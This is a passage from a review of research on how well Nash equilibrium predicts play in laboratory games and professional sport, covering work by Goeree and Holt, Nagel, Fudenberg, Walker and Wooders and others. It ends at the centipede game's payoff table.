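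Wolff made predictions like this from answers he had collected for an earlier paper and compared them with behaviour in eight other data sets, six of them from earlier studies. His predictions were more accurate than those of Fehr and Schmidt's model and a later model by Jasmina Arifovic and John Ledyard, particularly in two-player games. In seven of the eight data sets, the participants knew nothing about each other's preferences, so they could not have calculated the equilibrium.

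Wolff's results probably differ from those of Brunner and colleagues partly because Wolff measured how people respond to what others do, which includes their wish to repay kindness or meanness. Healy, like Brunner and colleagues, measured only how people rank divisions of money. The ultimatum experiments with different alternatives suggest that these rankings leave out something important.

Wolff's predictions also start from data much closer to the behaviour they are meant to predict. Asking people what they would contribute in a public-good game is a good way to forecast contributions, but the answers do not carry over to an auction or an ultimatum game, whereas Fehr and Schmidt hoped that α and β would. A correct forecast for a population also does not show that its members reached equilibrium. When Wolff looked at individuals in games with several equilibria, they most often chose the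 one that was best for everyone, but many chose on some other basis.

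## How well equilibrium predicts the first time a game is played

Initial play means the choices people make in an unfamiliar game without feedback. It tests whether people reason their way to equilibrium, but not whether they learn to play it. It also matters in practice, because economists use equilibrium to analyse decisions that people have little chance to practise, such as bidding for a rival company or threatening to strike.

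The best-known evidence comes from the Goeree and Holt paper that includes the game with the raised prize. It covers ten kinds of game, each played only once. For each kind, Goeree and Holt found payoffs at which Nash equilibrium or a refinement predicted behaviour well, and a change in those payoffs that made the prediction fail badly.

### The traveller's dilemma

In a story by the economist Kaushik Basu, an airline loses two travellers' identical items and asks each traveller separately what the item was worth. In Goeree and Holt's version, each player can claim any amount from $1.80 to $3.00, and both receive the lower of the two claims. If the claims differ, the player who claimed less also receives a bonus, and the player who claimed more pays a penalty of the same size.

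Suppose the penalty is 5 cents and both players claim $3.00. A player who switched to $2.99 would receive $2.99 plus 5 cents, or $3.04, so $3.00 is not a best response. The same argument rules out any other common claim above $1.80. If the claims differ, the higher claimant would do better by matching the lower claim. The only equilibrium is therefore for both to claim $1.80. The argument is the same for any penalty of more than one cent.

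| | Penalty of $1.80 | Penalty of 5 cents |
|---|---|---|
| **Equilibrium claim** | $1.80 | $1.80 |
| **Most common claim** | $1.80 (about 80% of players) | $3.00 (about 80% of players) |
| **Average claim** | $2.01 | $2.80 |

With the large penalty, equilibrium predicts what most people did. With the small one, most people made the claim furthest from the prediction.

Players could behave this way without working out the equilibrium. A player with no idea what the other will claim might treat every claim as equally likely. If the penalty is $1.80, that player does best with the equilibrium claim of $1.80, which earns about $3.60 on average, while claiming $3.00 earns only about 60 cents. If the penalty is 5 cents, the best claim is about $2.90, which earns $2.35 on average, compared with $1.85 for the equilibrium claim.

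Levine would point out that players facing the small penalty were close to equilibrium in money terms. When both claim $3.00, neither can gain more than 4 cents by changing claims. But this is true of every common claim from $1.81 to $3.00, so approximate equilibrium with a 4-cent tolerance rules out almost nothing here. With the $1.80 penalty, a player could gain $1.79 by undercutting a common claim of $3.00.

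### When only one player's payoff changes

The game with the raised prize is a version of matching pennies, in which Row wants the two choices to match and Column wants them to differ. When Goeree and Holt raised Row's payoff at Top-Left from 80 cents to $3.20, nearly all Row players chose Top. In another version, they lowered that payoff from 80 cents to 44. In equilibrium, Row should still play Top half the time, while Column should now play Left 91% of the time. But 8% of Row players chose Top, and 80% of Column players chose Left.

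Equilibrium was again roughly right about Column and badly wrong about Row. Yet most Row players chose the option with the higher average payoff, given how often Column players actually chose Left. In the 44-cent version, Top was worth about 43 cents on average and Bottom 48 cents. In the $3.20 version, Top was worth about 85 cents and Bottom about 74. Most Column players also made the more profitable choice in both versions. People can therefore be far from equilibrium and still earn well, because they need to predict their opponent's behaviour, and their opponent is not playing the equilibrium either.

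In both games, equilibrium succeeded when its prediction matched what a person unsure about the opponent would do. It failed when a change in payoffs gave such a person a clear reason to act differently but did not change their equilibrium strategy. Goeree and Holt similarly suggest that people make errors when thinking about what others will decide, and that unequal payoffs push these errors in a particular direction.

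A safe option can also draw players away from equilibrium. In another of the ten games, adapted from one by David Kreps, one of Column's options pays 30 cents whatever Row does, while each of the other three could lose Column a dollar or more. The safe option is not part of any equilibrium, because if Row expected it, Row would choose an action against which Column could earn 40 cents by switching. About two thirds of Column players still chose the safe option, which is the best response for anyone seriously unsure what Row will do.

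Ten pairs of games cannot show how often equilibrium fails, because Goeree and Holt picked the payoffs to produce the contrast.

### Guessing a fraction of the average

In the guessing game, everyone in a group picks a number from 0 to 100, and whoever is closest to two thirds of the average wins a prize. The average can't be above 100, so the target can't be above 67. If everyone realises this, nobody picks more than 67, and the target can't be above 44. Repeating this reasoning leaves only 0, which is the equilibrium.

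When Rosemarie Nagel ran the game with students in the 1990s, the average choice in the first round was about 37, so the target was about 24 and a player who chose 0 would have lost by a wide margin. Many choices were near 33, which is two thirds of 50, or near 22, which is two thirds of 33. A level-k model predicts these choices for people who take one or two steps of reasoning from a random starting point. In a version where the target was half the average, the average choice was about 27.

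Guesses also depend on who is playing. Richard Thaler ran the two-thirds version as a contest in the *Financial Times* in 1997, and the average entry was about 19, which made 13 the winning number. A similar contest in a Danish newspaper in 2005 drew more than 19,000 entries, and the winning number was about 22. Equilibrium predicts the same guess for students, financiers and newspaper readers, so it cannot explain why their guesses differ.

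Choices fall quickly when the game is repeated. Nagel had her groups play four rounds and told them the result after each one. By the last round, most choices in the half-the-average version were close to 0, while those in the two-thirds version had fallen a long way but were still clearly above 0.

Choices can move toward equilibrium like this without people getting any better at reasoning. Suppose that in each round everyone starts from the last average and reasons two steps from it. Each new average is then 4/9 (two thirds of two thirds) of the one before, so it falls from 37 to about 16, then 7, then 3. Nagel found no sign that people took more steps in later rounds. In this game, repeating a few steps of reasoning over enough rounds leads to the same choice as reasoning without limit. The 11–20 game lacks this property, which may be why repetition changed play there so little.

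### How much of the predictable behaviour a model captures

To find out how well equilibrium does in general, researchers need many games that nobody chose to make a point, and a common scale for comparing theories. In 2022 Drew Fudenberg and three colleagues proposed a scale they called completeness. It compares a model's prediction errors with those of two benchmarks, a naive baseline and the best predictor available:

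completeness = (error of baseline − error of model) / (error of baseline − error of best predictor).

In games, the baseline is usually random guessing, which assigns every action the same probability. A model scores 0% if it predicts only as well as guessing, 100% if it predicts as well as the best predictor, and below 0% if it predicts worse than guessing. Researchers measure the errors on data they did not use to fit the model, since otherwise a model could score well by reproducing the data it was fitted to.

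The best predictor matters because people playing the same game make different choices. If 70% of players choose Top and 30% choose Bottom, no theory based on the payoffs alone can predict who will choose which, so it would be unfair to mark a theory down for failing to. Researchers usually estimate the best achievable accuracy by training a machine-learning model on a large set of choices, so a completeness score depends on how good that model is, as well as on the games and the measure of error.

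### Two thousand games with two actions each

Zhu, Peterson and colleagues, in *Capturing the complexity of human strategic decision-making with machine learning*, applied this measure to 93,460 choices by 4,673 Americans recruited online. A computer generated 1,208 games in which each of two players has two actions. People played them from both sides, which makes 2,416 different decisions. Each participant played 20 games against changing opponents and saw no results until the end.

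| Model | Completeness |
|---|---|
| Nash equilibrium | 22% |
| Level 1, with noise and risk aversion | 82% |
| Level 2, with noise, risk aversion and separate beliefs about the opponent's noise | 86% |
| The same level-2 model, with both kinds of noise varying by game | 96% |
| A mixture of levels, with the mixture and both kinds of noise varying by game | 97% |
| Neural network with no theory built in | 100% by definition |

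The level-1 model assumes that players expect their opponents to choose at random. With the same settings in every game, it captures nearly four times as much of the predictable variation as Nash equilibrium does.

The score for Nash was 24% in the preprint, while the scores of 82% and 97% did not change on publication. The preprint also shows that even 24% is generous. Zhu, Peterson and colleagues (2024) measured errors in two ways and averaged the resulting scores, except in the case of Nash equilibrium. One measure was the average squared difference between the predicted and actual share of people choosing an action. This was 0.0073 for the neural network and 0.0875 for random guessing, but 0.1625 for Nash equilibrium. On this measure, its completeness would be

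(0.0875 − 0.1625) / (0.0875 − 0.0073) ≈ −94%.

The 24% comes entirely from the other measure, *R*², which here reflects how closely the predictions rise and fall with the actual shares, regardless of how extreme the predictions are. Averaging the two measures, as for the other models, would have given about −35%.

Nash equilibrium does so badly on squared error because its predictions are too extreme. When an equilibrium consists of fixed actions, it predicts that everyone will choose one action and nobody the other. Suppose 70% of people choose the predicted action. The squared error is 0.3² = 0.09, whereas a guess of 50% would have an error of 0.2² = 0.04. A prediction of 100% has a smaller error than that guess only when more than 75% of people choose the predicted action. If Zhu and colleagues had moved every Nash prediction towards 50% by the amount that fits best, the predictions would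 have scored about 24% on squared error as well. Equilibrium therefore contains some information about which way people lean in a new game, but its probabilities, taken literally, are less accurate than a guess of 50%.

### What the big improvement comes from

The preprint's full list of models points to allowing for mistakes as the source of most of the improvement over Nash equilibrium, from 22% to 82%. Quantal response equilibrium, which assumes correct beliefs, scored 76.5%, and level-1 reasoning with noise but no risk aversion scored 77.5%. The two models make entirely different assumptions about what people believe, but both allow for mistakes, and they predict almost equally well. The jump to 82% therefore doesn't show that people ignore equilibrium and reason only one step ahead.

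The choice of games may have made the difference harder to see. Zhu and colleagues left out every game without an equilibrium in fixed actions, so their sample has nothing like the 9-1 game or matching pennies, where people have to be unpredictable. In many of the remaining games, at least one player has an action that is best whatever the other does, and nearly every theory predicts that the player will choose it. The researchers deliberately generated fewer examples of these types, with 3 for each type where both players have such an action and 22 for each type where neither does. This design is reasonable, but a different mix would have changed every model's score.

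The stakes were also very small. Participants earned $2 for taking part and a bonus of at most 50 cents, based on one of their 20 games chosen at random. Choosing an action that was better by 10 points in a single game therefore raised their pay by only half a cent on average. Some of the noise in the data may come from people who saw little reason to concentrate.

The neural network is a good benchmark. Only about 39 people made each decision, so chance alone would produce a squared error of roughly 0.004. The network's error of 0.0073 is not far above this, so it probably captures about 96% of what any model could predict from the payoffs.

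### Harder games are noisier

Zhu and colleagues gained about another ten points by letting the amount of noise vary between games. They trained a neural network to set the noise from each game's payoffs and kept the rest of the behavioural model the same. The idea is that people are more likely to find their best response in some games than in others.

One of their sample games shows why.

| | Other player chooses C | Other player chooses D |
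|---|---|---|
| **You choose A** | 17, 20 | 30, 7 |
| **You choose B** | 34, 2 | 15, 2 |

If you treat C and D as equally likely, A is worth 23.5 points and B is worth 24.5, so they look almost equally good. But the other player never does worse by choosing C and may do much better. You have to study the other player's payoffs to notice this, but once you do, B is clearly right, since it pays 34 instead of 17. Even comparing your own payoffs takes some effort, because A is better in one column and B in the other. If B were better in both columns, you could see the answer immediately.

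The researchers found that people's choices were noisier when one player could earn much more than the other, payoffs varied widely, finding the equilibrium took more steps, or the two actions were hard to compare. Choices were less noisy when some equilibrium gave both players their highest possible payoff.

Zhu and colleagues combined these features into an index of complexity and tested it in a preregistered experiment with 500 new games and 1,008 new participants. People took longer over games that scored higher on the index and were less sure that they had chosen well, but the correlations were modest, at 0.23 and 0.24. The features explained only a third of the variation in noise in the original experiment, so most of what the network had learned about which games are noisy remains unexplained.

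The model in which everything varies by game deserves some suspicion, because in a game with two actions, a theorist who can choose any amount of noise can match any frequency between 50% and 100% for the action with the higher expected payoff. The network had to set the noise for games it had not seen, so its 97% does measure prediction. But that success is due largely to the network and only partly to the theory of noisy best responses it was combined with.

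### How much a model rules out

A model that can fit anything will score well on completeness, given enough data. Fudenberg, Gao and Liang, in *How Flexible Is That Functional Form?*, propose a companion measure, restrictiveness, to detect such models. They invent a large number of data sets at random, fit the model to each one and record how far its best fit is from the invented data. Then

restrictiveness = average distance of the model from the invented data / average distance of the baseline from the invented data.

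Restrictiveness runs from 0, for a model that can fit every invented data set perfectly, to 1, for a model that fits them no better than the baseline. The invented data can be made to follow basic rules that every model under comparison obeys, so that the models get no credit for obeying them. The ideal model fits real behaviour well and invented behaviour badly, because its success must then come from something particular about how people behave.

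The measure of restrictiveness uses distance because counting exact fits can mislead. Fudenberg and colleagues imagine an experiment with two conditions, each of which produces a number between 0 and 1. One model requires the second number to be larger than the first. Another divides the square of possible results into a fine chessboard and allows only the black squares. Each model exactly fits half of all possible results. But the chessboard model is always very close to the data, even when it doesn't fit exactly, so its restrictiveness is 0.02, compared with 0.30 for the first model.

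Their clearest example of a flexible model that fits well comes from gambling, where there is only one player. Prospect theory, which allows people to distort probabilities, has a completeness of 95% in predicting how much people think simple lotteries are worth. A rival theory based on disappointment reaches 27%. But prospect theory's restrictiveness on the same lotteries is only 0.28, compared with 0.47 for its rival. With three adjustable numbers, it could have fitted almost any pattern of answers in which people prefer plainly better lotteries, so its success is much weaker evidence than the 95% suggests. Lotteries with six possible prizes are a sterner test, because prospect theory's restrictiveness rises to 0.83 on them.

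Fudenberg and colleagues tested three models of play on 466 games with three actions per player, and the models performed very differently.

| Model | Restrictiveness | Completeness |
|---|---|---|
| Cognitive hierarchy, without errors | 0.992 | 44% |
| Level 1, with logit errors | 0.970 | 73% |
| Cognitive hierarchy, with logit errors | 0.971 | 73% |

All three models rule out almost all possible patterns of play. They fit real behaviour far better than invented behaviour, so their completeness scores do not come from flexibility. This partly answers the complaint by Haile and colleagues that a theory of errors can fit any result. A model that uses the logit formula with the same precision in hundreds of games can fit very little besides real behaviour.

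Nash equilibrium was not among the models in this comparison, but we can still place it on the scale. With a rule for choosing among equilibria, it makes one prediction per game and has no parameters to adjust, so it rules out at least as much as any of these models. This would be a great strength if it predicted well.

### Are people thinking about their opponents at all?

Adding logit errors to the cognitive hierarchy model raises its completeness in the table from 44% to 73%. A level-1 model with the same kind of errors scores within a fraction of a percentage point of that, even though its players ignore the opponent's payoffs. Fudenberg and colleagues take this to mean that first-time play in many of these experiments is "rather unstrategic".

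Other evidence suggests that this goes too far. When d'Eon and colleagues left the higher-level players out of both GameNet and their own network, their network predicted much worse because it could not represent strategic reasoning. In Zhu and colleagues' data, moving from a level-1 model to a level-2 model with beliefs about the opponent's noise added four percentage points when the noise was the same in every game, and five when it varied.

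These findings are compatible if most people mainly compare their own payoffs, and some also consider the opponent's when that is easy. A simple model of self-centred players would then predict most choices, and only a very accurate model would need to include the opponent's payoffs. People who choose this way reason very differently from the players Nash imagined, who deduce the equilibrium.

### Predicting without fitting first

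Completeness and restrictiveness both allow researchers to fit a model to some of the data before testing it on the rest. Someone forecasting play in a new game has no such data and can use only the theory and any earlier estimates of its parameters.

Einsiedler (2026), in *Comparing the Empirical Content of Economic Theories*, adapts both measures to this situation. She draws a theory's parameters from the range of values that earlier studies found, instead of fitting them. On lotteries, prospect theory keeps about two thirds of its completeness under this harsher test, while the theory based on disappointment keeps only 3%. The test also makes prospect theory look less flexible, because the fairly narrow range of parameters that its users expect excludes a great deal, even though the formula itself excludes little.

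For games, Manning and Horton's experiment with variants of the 11–20 game comes closest to such a test. They defined a family of 883,320 games by varying the range of numbers, the size of the bonus and the condition for winning it. In one example, players choose a number from 5 to 14, receive two points fewer than that number, and get 10 more points if their numbers differ by exactly 6. Manning and Horton drew 1,500 games from the family and assigned about three people to each.

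Manning and Horton's AI agents were copies of GPT-4o, an OpenAI language model, with instructions such as to vary between one, two and three steps of reasoning. Months before creating the new games, they chose the mix of instructions to match the 108 students in the original 11–20 experiment. They fixed the average level in the cognitive hierarchy model at 1.5, a typical value in earlier work. For Nash equilibrium, they needed a rule for choosing among equilibria, since one game had 10,051 symmetric ones. They used a version of Harsanyi and Selten's theory and assumed that people follow the chosen equilibrium 80% of the time and otherwise pick at random.

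Nash equilibrium predicted the actual choices slightly better than the cognitive hierarchy model, which behavioural economists had designed to replace it. The agents' advantages over Nash equilibrium (1.38) and the cognitive hierarchy model (1.48) are multiplicative averages, so dividing one by the other shows that Nash equilibrium gave the actual choices about 1.48/1.38 ≈ 1.07 times as much probability as the cognitive hierarchy model did.

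This is a small victory, because Nash equilibrium and the cognitive hierarchy model both predicted worse than random guessing. The agents gave people's choices only 1.22 times as much probability as a uniform guess did, so the uniform guess beat Nash equilibrium by a factor of about 1.13 and the cognitive hierarchy model by about 1.21. Overconfidence is again the likely reason. If a game has ten possible numbers and everyone chooses the same one in equilibrium, a theory that allows for 20% random play still gives that number a probability of 82% and each of the others only 2%. It beats a uniform guess only if more than about 43% of people choose the equilibrium number.

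The result is also weak evidence about behavioural models in general. Manning and Horton tested a cognitive hierarchy in which everyone above level 0 makes a perfect best response, and this was also the weakest of the three models on Fudenberg and colleagues' games. A version with logit errors might have done much better. Manning and Horton acknowledge that a different average level might have done much better too, though they could not have known which level before seeing the data. They also added the comparison with this model after publishing a first version of the paper, so it was not part of their preregistered plan.

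The agents predicted people's choices better than any formula, but those choices remained hard to predict. Participants had between 5 and 20 numbers to choose from, and 24% picked the one that the agents rated most likely, while 53% picked one of the agents' top three. When the researchers asked GPT-4o to play without further instructions, its answers predicted people's choices worse than a uniform guess. Its predictions improved when it was told to reason a few steps ahead, with a mix of reasoning levels that matched a small group of students in Tel Aviv. The level-k idea thus carried over to unfamiliar games when a language model interpreted it, even though the standard level-k formula did not.

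## Whether people mix unpredictably, in laboratories and in professional sport

Zhu and colleagues left out games like matching pennies, in which an opponent can beat anyone whose next move is predictable. The equilibria of such games are mixed, and they imply two things that researchers can test without knowing the payoffs:

- **Equal win rates.** Every action that a player uses succeeds equally often. If one did better, the player should use it more.
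- **Independence.** A player's choices follow no pattern from one play to the next, because an opponent could exploit a pattern.

Walker and Wooders illustrate the first of these in *Minimax Play at Wimbledon* (2001) with invented numbers for a tennis serve. The server aims left or right, and the receiver leans left or right in anticipation.

| Server's chance of winning the point | Receiver leans left | Receiver leans right |
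|---|---|---|
| **Serve to the left** | 58% | 79% |
| **Serve to the right** | 73% | 49% |

If the receiver leans left two thirds of the time, as in equilibrium, the server wins 65% of points on serves to either side. If the receiver leans left only half the time, the server wins 68.5% of points on serves to the left and 61% on serves to the right. The server's win rates therefore show whether the receiver is mixing correctly, even if nobody recorded which way the receiver leaned.

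### Cards and rock-paper-scissors

In 1987 Barry O'Neill published an experiment in which 25 pairs of people played a card game 105 times. In each round, both players chose an Ace, a Two, a Three or a Joker, and the winner received five cents. One player won if both chose Jokers or if they chose different number cards, and the other won otherwise. In equilibrium, both players choose the Joker 40% of the time and each number card 20% of the time.

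On average, O'Neill's players came very close to equilibrium, playing the Joker in 39% of their 5,250 choices. But individual rates ranged from 16% to 72%, a far wider spread than chance would produce. James Brown and Robert Rosenthal reanalysed the data in 1990 and disputed O'Neill's favourable reading. Walker and Wooders later ran their own tests and rejected equilibrium play about as often. Win rates for the Joker and the number cards differed significantly for 10 of the 50 players, when chance alone would produce two or three. The tests rejected independence between successive choices for 15 players, 13 of whom had switched too often between the Joker and the number cards.

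Some players missed many chances to win. In one pair, the first player chose the Joker 72% of the time, and the second player won whenever both chose it. The second player won 83% of the rounds in which they played the Joker and 21% of those in which they played a number card, yet they played the Joker only a third of the time and won 42% of rounds overall. Playing it every time would have won them 72% of rounds, if the first player had carried on as before.

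Walker and Wooders cite a 1972 survey of psychology experiments in which people who tried to produce random sequences generally switched between items too often.

People follow patterns in rock-paper-scissors too. Earlier studies, cited in *Discovering Differences in Strategic Behavior between Humans and LLMs* (Wang, Kasenberg and colleagues, 2026), found that people favour rock on the first move, and that they tend to repeat a move that has just won and change one that has just lost. Wang and colleagues also analysed 129,087 choices by 411 people who played 300-round games against computer programs. Some programs followed fixed patterns with occasional random moves, while others looked for patterns in the person's play and countered them. People beat the simpler fixed-pattern programs much more often than chance but did no better than chance against the three most complex ones.

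The researchers used an AI system to search for short computer programs that predicted the human choices. The simplest program that did this well learned which moves had worked well after each combination of moves in the previous round, and counted how often the opponent had made each move. It predicted people's choices much better than the equilibrium, in which every move is equally likely. However, equilibrium play was not the best response to these opponents, because anyone who spotted the pattern in their moves could beat them. The data are therefore better evidence of how well people detect patterns than of whether they would reach equilibrium against each other.

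### Serves at Wimbledon

Professional athletes have years of practice and strong incentives, which O'Neill's participants lacked. Walker and Wooders watched videotapes of ten long matches between leading male tennis players from 1974 to 1997, most of them finals of major tournaments. They divided each match into four "point games" by who was serving and from which half of the court, because a player's strengths may differ between the two halves. This gave 40 point games with 3,026 first serves to the left or right.

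Walker and Wooders tested whether the server in each of 40 point games won equally often when serving left and right. At the 5% level, the test wrongly rejects a true hypothesis one time in twenty, so equilibrium play should produce about two rejections in 40. They found one, in the 1995 US Open final. Serving to Andre Agassi from the right half of the court, Pete Sampras won 61% of points when he served left and 85% when he served right. A joint test of all 40 point games also did not reject equilibrium play.

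Independence did not hold. Like O'Neill's players, the professionals changed direction too often, though to a lesser degree.

The equal win rates are weaker evidence than they look, because the average point game had only about 76 serves. *Minimax Under Pressure* (2025) points out that the two win rates differed by at least five percentage points in 29 of the 40 point games. Walker and Wooders estimated that if every receiver in their illustration had leaned left half the time instead of two thirds, their joint test would have missed the difference 42% of the time. They also acknowledged that choosing long matches may have favoured the theory, since a match may last longer when both players are in equilibrium.

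### Penalty kicks

A football penalty is a similar contest between a kicker and a goalkeeper. In 2002, Pierre-André Chiappori, Steven Levitt and Timothy Groseclose published a study of all 459 penalties taken over three years in the top French and Italian leagues. As their model predicted, kickers chose the centre more often than goalkeepers did. The researchers also tested whether the 27 kickers with at least five penalties each scored at the same rate whichever direction they chose. They rejected equal rates at the 10% level for five kickers, compared with 2.7 expected by chance.

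Ignacio Palacios-Huerta collected 1,417 penalties for a 2003 study of 22 kickers and 20 goalkeepers who had each been involved in at least 30 penalties. He rejected equal scoring rates at the 5% level for two of the kickers, about as many as chance would produce.

Both studies had to combine penalties against different goalkeepers, because a kicker rarely faces the same one often. Suppose a kicker scores 90% of the time on either side against a weak goalkeeper, with 40 kicks to the left and 10 to the right. Against a strong goalkeeper he scores 60% on either side, with 10 kicks to the left and 40 to the right. His combined scoring rate is 84% on the left and 66% on the right, even though the rates are equal against each goalkeeper. Combining contests can also hide real differences. Chiappori and his colleagues worked out which predictions still hold when contests are combined, but Gauriot,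 Page and Wooders note in *Expertise, gender, and equilibrium play* (2023) that Palacios-Huerta's analysis ignores the problem.

### Half a million serves

Gauriot and colleagues studied tennis again with far more data. Hawk-Eye, a camera system that tracks the ball, had recorded 465,262 serves in 3,172 professional matches between 2005 and 2009.

Walker and Wooders' joint test does not work on a data set like this. It calculates a p-value for each point game, which is the probability of a gap in win rates at least as large as the observed one if the true rates are equal. It then checks whether the p-values are spread out as they should be in equilibrium. But the p-values are approximate, and the error is larger when there are few serves. The error is too small to matter with 40 point games, but with thousands it makes the test reject equality even when the true win rates are equal. When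 Gauriot and colleagues simulated 7,000 point games of 30 serves each with equal true win rates, the test rejected equality every time.

They replaced the approximate formula with exact probabilities. With so few serves, an exact p-value can take only certain values, so they filled the gaps between these values with random draws. Their test wrongly rejects equal win rates only about 5% of the time. It is also very sensitive. If every receiver in the illustration leaned left 65% of the time instead of 66.7%, the two win rates would differ by three quarters of a percentage point, yet the test would detect the difference 85% of the time.

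The test uses random draws, so the same data can give a different result each time. For this reason, the researchers ran it 10,000 times on each set of serves and on O'Neill's data.

| Data | Share of runs rejecting equal win rates at the 5% level |
|---|---|
| Men's first serves | 0.01% |
| Men's second serves | 2.6% |
| Women's first serves | 44.7% |
| Women's second serves | 16.0% |
| O'Neill's card game | 100% |

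The 44.7% means that the evidence on women's first serves is borderline, since the test's result depends on the draws. The result for men strongly supports equal win rates, because the test could have detected even a small difference. These figures are not probabilities that equilibrium is false.

The departure among women also appears to be small. Gauriot and colleagues estimate that the test would give about the same result if receivers in the illustration leaned left 65.3% of the time. An opponent who fully exploited this would raise her chance of winning an evenly matched three-set match from 50% to 51.4%, which they consider an overestimate.

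They then divided the matches by the ranking of the receiver, whose behaviour determines whether the server's win rates are equal. Among men, win rates fitted equilibrium for receivers in both halves of the ranking. Among women, they fitted when the receiver was in the better half, roughly the top 17, and clearly did not when she was in the lower half. But a less sensitive test without random draws, reported in an appendix, did not reject equal win rates for either group of women. The evidence that better players are closer to equilibrium therefore depends partly on the choice of test.

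Gauriot and colleagues suggest that the difference between men and women comes from the speed of the serve. Men's first serves average 160 kilometres an hour and women's 135, so a man who anticipates serves badly may not win enough to reach the main tournaments, while a woman with the same weakness can make up for it in the rest of the rally. They did not test this conjecture.

Both men's and women's serves clearly depended on the direction of the previous serve. The estimates imply that after serving to the right, a man who otherwise splits his serves evenly serves right again 42% of the time, and a woman 34%. This tendency to switch sides was weaker among higher-ranked men but did not vary with ranking among women.

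### Whether the last serve matters

In *Disequilibrium Play in Tennis*, Anderson, Rosen and colleagues (2024) argue that even the best players choose their serve directions poorly, and that earlier tests missed this because they averaged over too many situations. Anderson and colleagues added serves aimed at the receiver's body to those aimed left and right. They treated the server's goal as winning the whole service game, which takes at least four points and a lead of two. They also allowed for "muscle memory", the possibility that the direction of previous serves may affect how well the server hits the next one or the receiver returns it.

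They studied ten pairings of server and receiver among six men who had all been ranked first in the world, using volunteers' records of their matches. For each pairing they estimated how often the server chose each direction, the chance that the serve landed in, and the chance that the server won the rally if it did. They let these estimates differ between first and second serves, between the two halves of the court, and by whether the server repeated the direction of the previous first serve to the same half. If a server mixes all three directions in equilibrium, each must offer the same chance of winning as the others in any given situation.

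This test rejected equal win rates for individual points in nine of the ten pairings, the exception being Roger Federer's serves to Novak Djokovic. When the researchers left out muscle memory, it rejected them in only two. They also tested the chance of winning the whole service game, and a cautious version of that test rejected equality in six pairings.

Anderson and colleagues then calculated the best serve in every situation, assuming that the receiver did not adapt.

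| Server and receiver | Service games won with actual serves (estimated) | Service games won with best serves (estimated) |
|---|---|---|
| Nadal to Djokovic | 71% | 92% |
| Murray to Djokovic | 72% | 87% |
| Djokovic to Nadal | 85% | 94% |
| Federer to Djokovic | 82% | 88% |

The gains are large partly because tennis scoring magnifies small improvements on each point. A server who wins 50% of points wins 50% of service games, but one who wins 55% of points wins 62% of games. The researchers also found gains for women and on other court surfaces, and generally larger gains for servers who were winning less often.

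They do not recommend these strategies to players, because receivers would eventually notice and adjust. The results still conflict with equilibrium, in which servers would have nothing to gain even if receivers never adjusted. But players could not expect to sustain the gains shown in the table for long.

The estimates may also be too high because a method that picks the best-looking serve in every situation will sometimes pick one that merely had a lucky record. Anderson and colleagues checked for this by testing their strategies against 500 randomly altered sets of probabilities, but they centred the alterations on the same estimates they had used to choose the strategies, so any luck in those estimates remained. Choosing the strategies from half of the matches and testing them on the other half would be more convincing.

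The role of muscle memory is another weak point. The last serve clearly affected where players served next in nine of the ten pairings, but it had a statistically significant effect on the results of serves in only two. The researchers suggest that receivers may anticipate the server's habits and cancel out their effect. If so, it is harder to explain why allowing for muscle memory reveals such unequal win rates. Franc Klaassen and Jan Magnus had earlier studied the choice between a difficult serve and a safe one. They also found that players did not choose perfectly, but they judged the players' losses "not large".

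If muscle memory makes the last serve affect the next one, a player in equilibrium may have good reason to take the last serve into account. Excessive switching therefore proves that a server is out of equilibrium only if past serves make no difference.

### How both tennis findings can hold

Gauriot and colleagues compared average win rates for left and right serves within each match, while Anderson and colleagues compared win rates after particular earlier serves. Suppose a server wins 70% of points after changing direction and 60% after repeating it, and half the serves to each side are changes of direction. Serves to the left and right then both win 65% overall, but the server could win 70% by changing direction every time, until the receiver noticed. Equal averages are necessary for equilibrium in the simple model of the serve, but they don't show that a player has no better strategy.

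*Minimax Under Pressure* examines ten of the best male tennis servers from 2010 to 2015, separating tie-break points and points where the server was close to losing the game from the rest. It tests whether win rates were equal in all three serve directions and whether players served in the same proportions under pressure as at other times. A joint test rejected these two conditions at the 5% level for six of the ten players. Few of the tests that ignored pressure rejected equilibrium.

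Most of these players used their better serves more often under pressure. From the left half of the court, for example, John Isner won 72% of ordinary points when he served wide and 65% when he served down the middle, yet he served down the middle more often. On pressure points he preferred to serve wide. Saving the better serve may be sensible, according to the paper, because a receiver who sees a serve less often has less chance to get used to it. If so, the error lies in treating every point as a separate game, not in the players' choices. The study also combined matches against different opponents of similar rank and playing style, so some of the unequal win rates could have the same cause as the penalty kicker's above.

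### Baseball, American football and the return to the laboratory

Other sports offer more data but are harder to model. In *Professionals Do Not Play Minimax*, Kenneth Kovash and Steven Levitt (2009) examined more than three million baseball pitches and about 125,000 decisions to run or pass in American football. They found that pitchers threw too many fastballs, football teams passed too little, and both switched too often between options. Anderson and colleagues cite a later baseball study by Vivek Bhattacharya and Greg Howard, which likewise found that some types of pitch produced better results than others.

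These results count against the idea that experience and high stakes are enough to produce equilibrium. But a fastball can also affect how a batter handles the next pitch, and a run can affect how a defence lines up for the next play. Unequal success rates are therefore easier to interpret in tennis, where each point is either won or lost.

If professionals do learn to be unpredictable, they might carry that skill into unfamiliar games. Palacios-Huerta and Oscar Volij reported in 2008 that professional soccer players played close to equilibrium in abstract laboratory games. Levitt, John List and David Reiley could not reproduce the result in 2010. They tested American professional soccer players, world-class poker players, professional bridge players and students, and none of the groups came close to equilibrium.

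Wooders reanalysed Palacios-Huerta and Volij's data in the same year and concluded that the footballers had not played the equilibrium either. Those who chose an action too often in the first half of the experiment tended to choose it too rarely in the second. This brought their totals close to the equilibrium proportions, but if they had chosen at random, an excess in the first half would not have made a shortfall in the second more likely.

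## Whether people follow the refinements: backward induction and signalling

Rock-paper-scissors and O'Neill's card game each have a single equilibrium, so refinements have nothing to rule out. Refinements matter in games where players move in turn, or where one player knows something that another does not. Experimenters have often tested backward induction with the centipede game, which the economist Robert Rosenthal introduced in 1981.

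### A pot that keeps doubling

Two players face one pot of 40 cents and another of 10 cents. The first player can end the game by taking the larger pot and leaving the other player the smaller one, or can pass. Passing doubles both pots and gives the other player the same choice. *Do Unto Others Before They Do Unto You* (1994), an article in Caltech's magazine Engineering & Science, gives the payoffs for a four-move version.

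| How the game ends | First player gets | Second player gets |
|---|---|---|
| First player takes at move 1 | $0.40 | $0.10 |
| Second player takes at move 2 | $0.20 | $0.80 |
| First player takes at move 3 | $1.60 | $0.40 |
| Second player takes at move 4 | $0.80 | $3.20 |
| Nobody takes | $6.40 | $1.60 |

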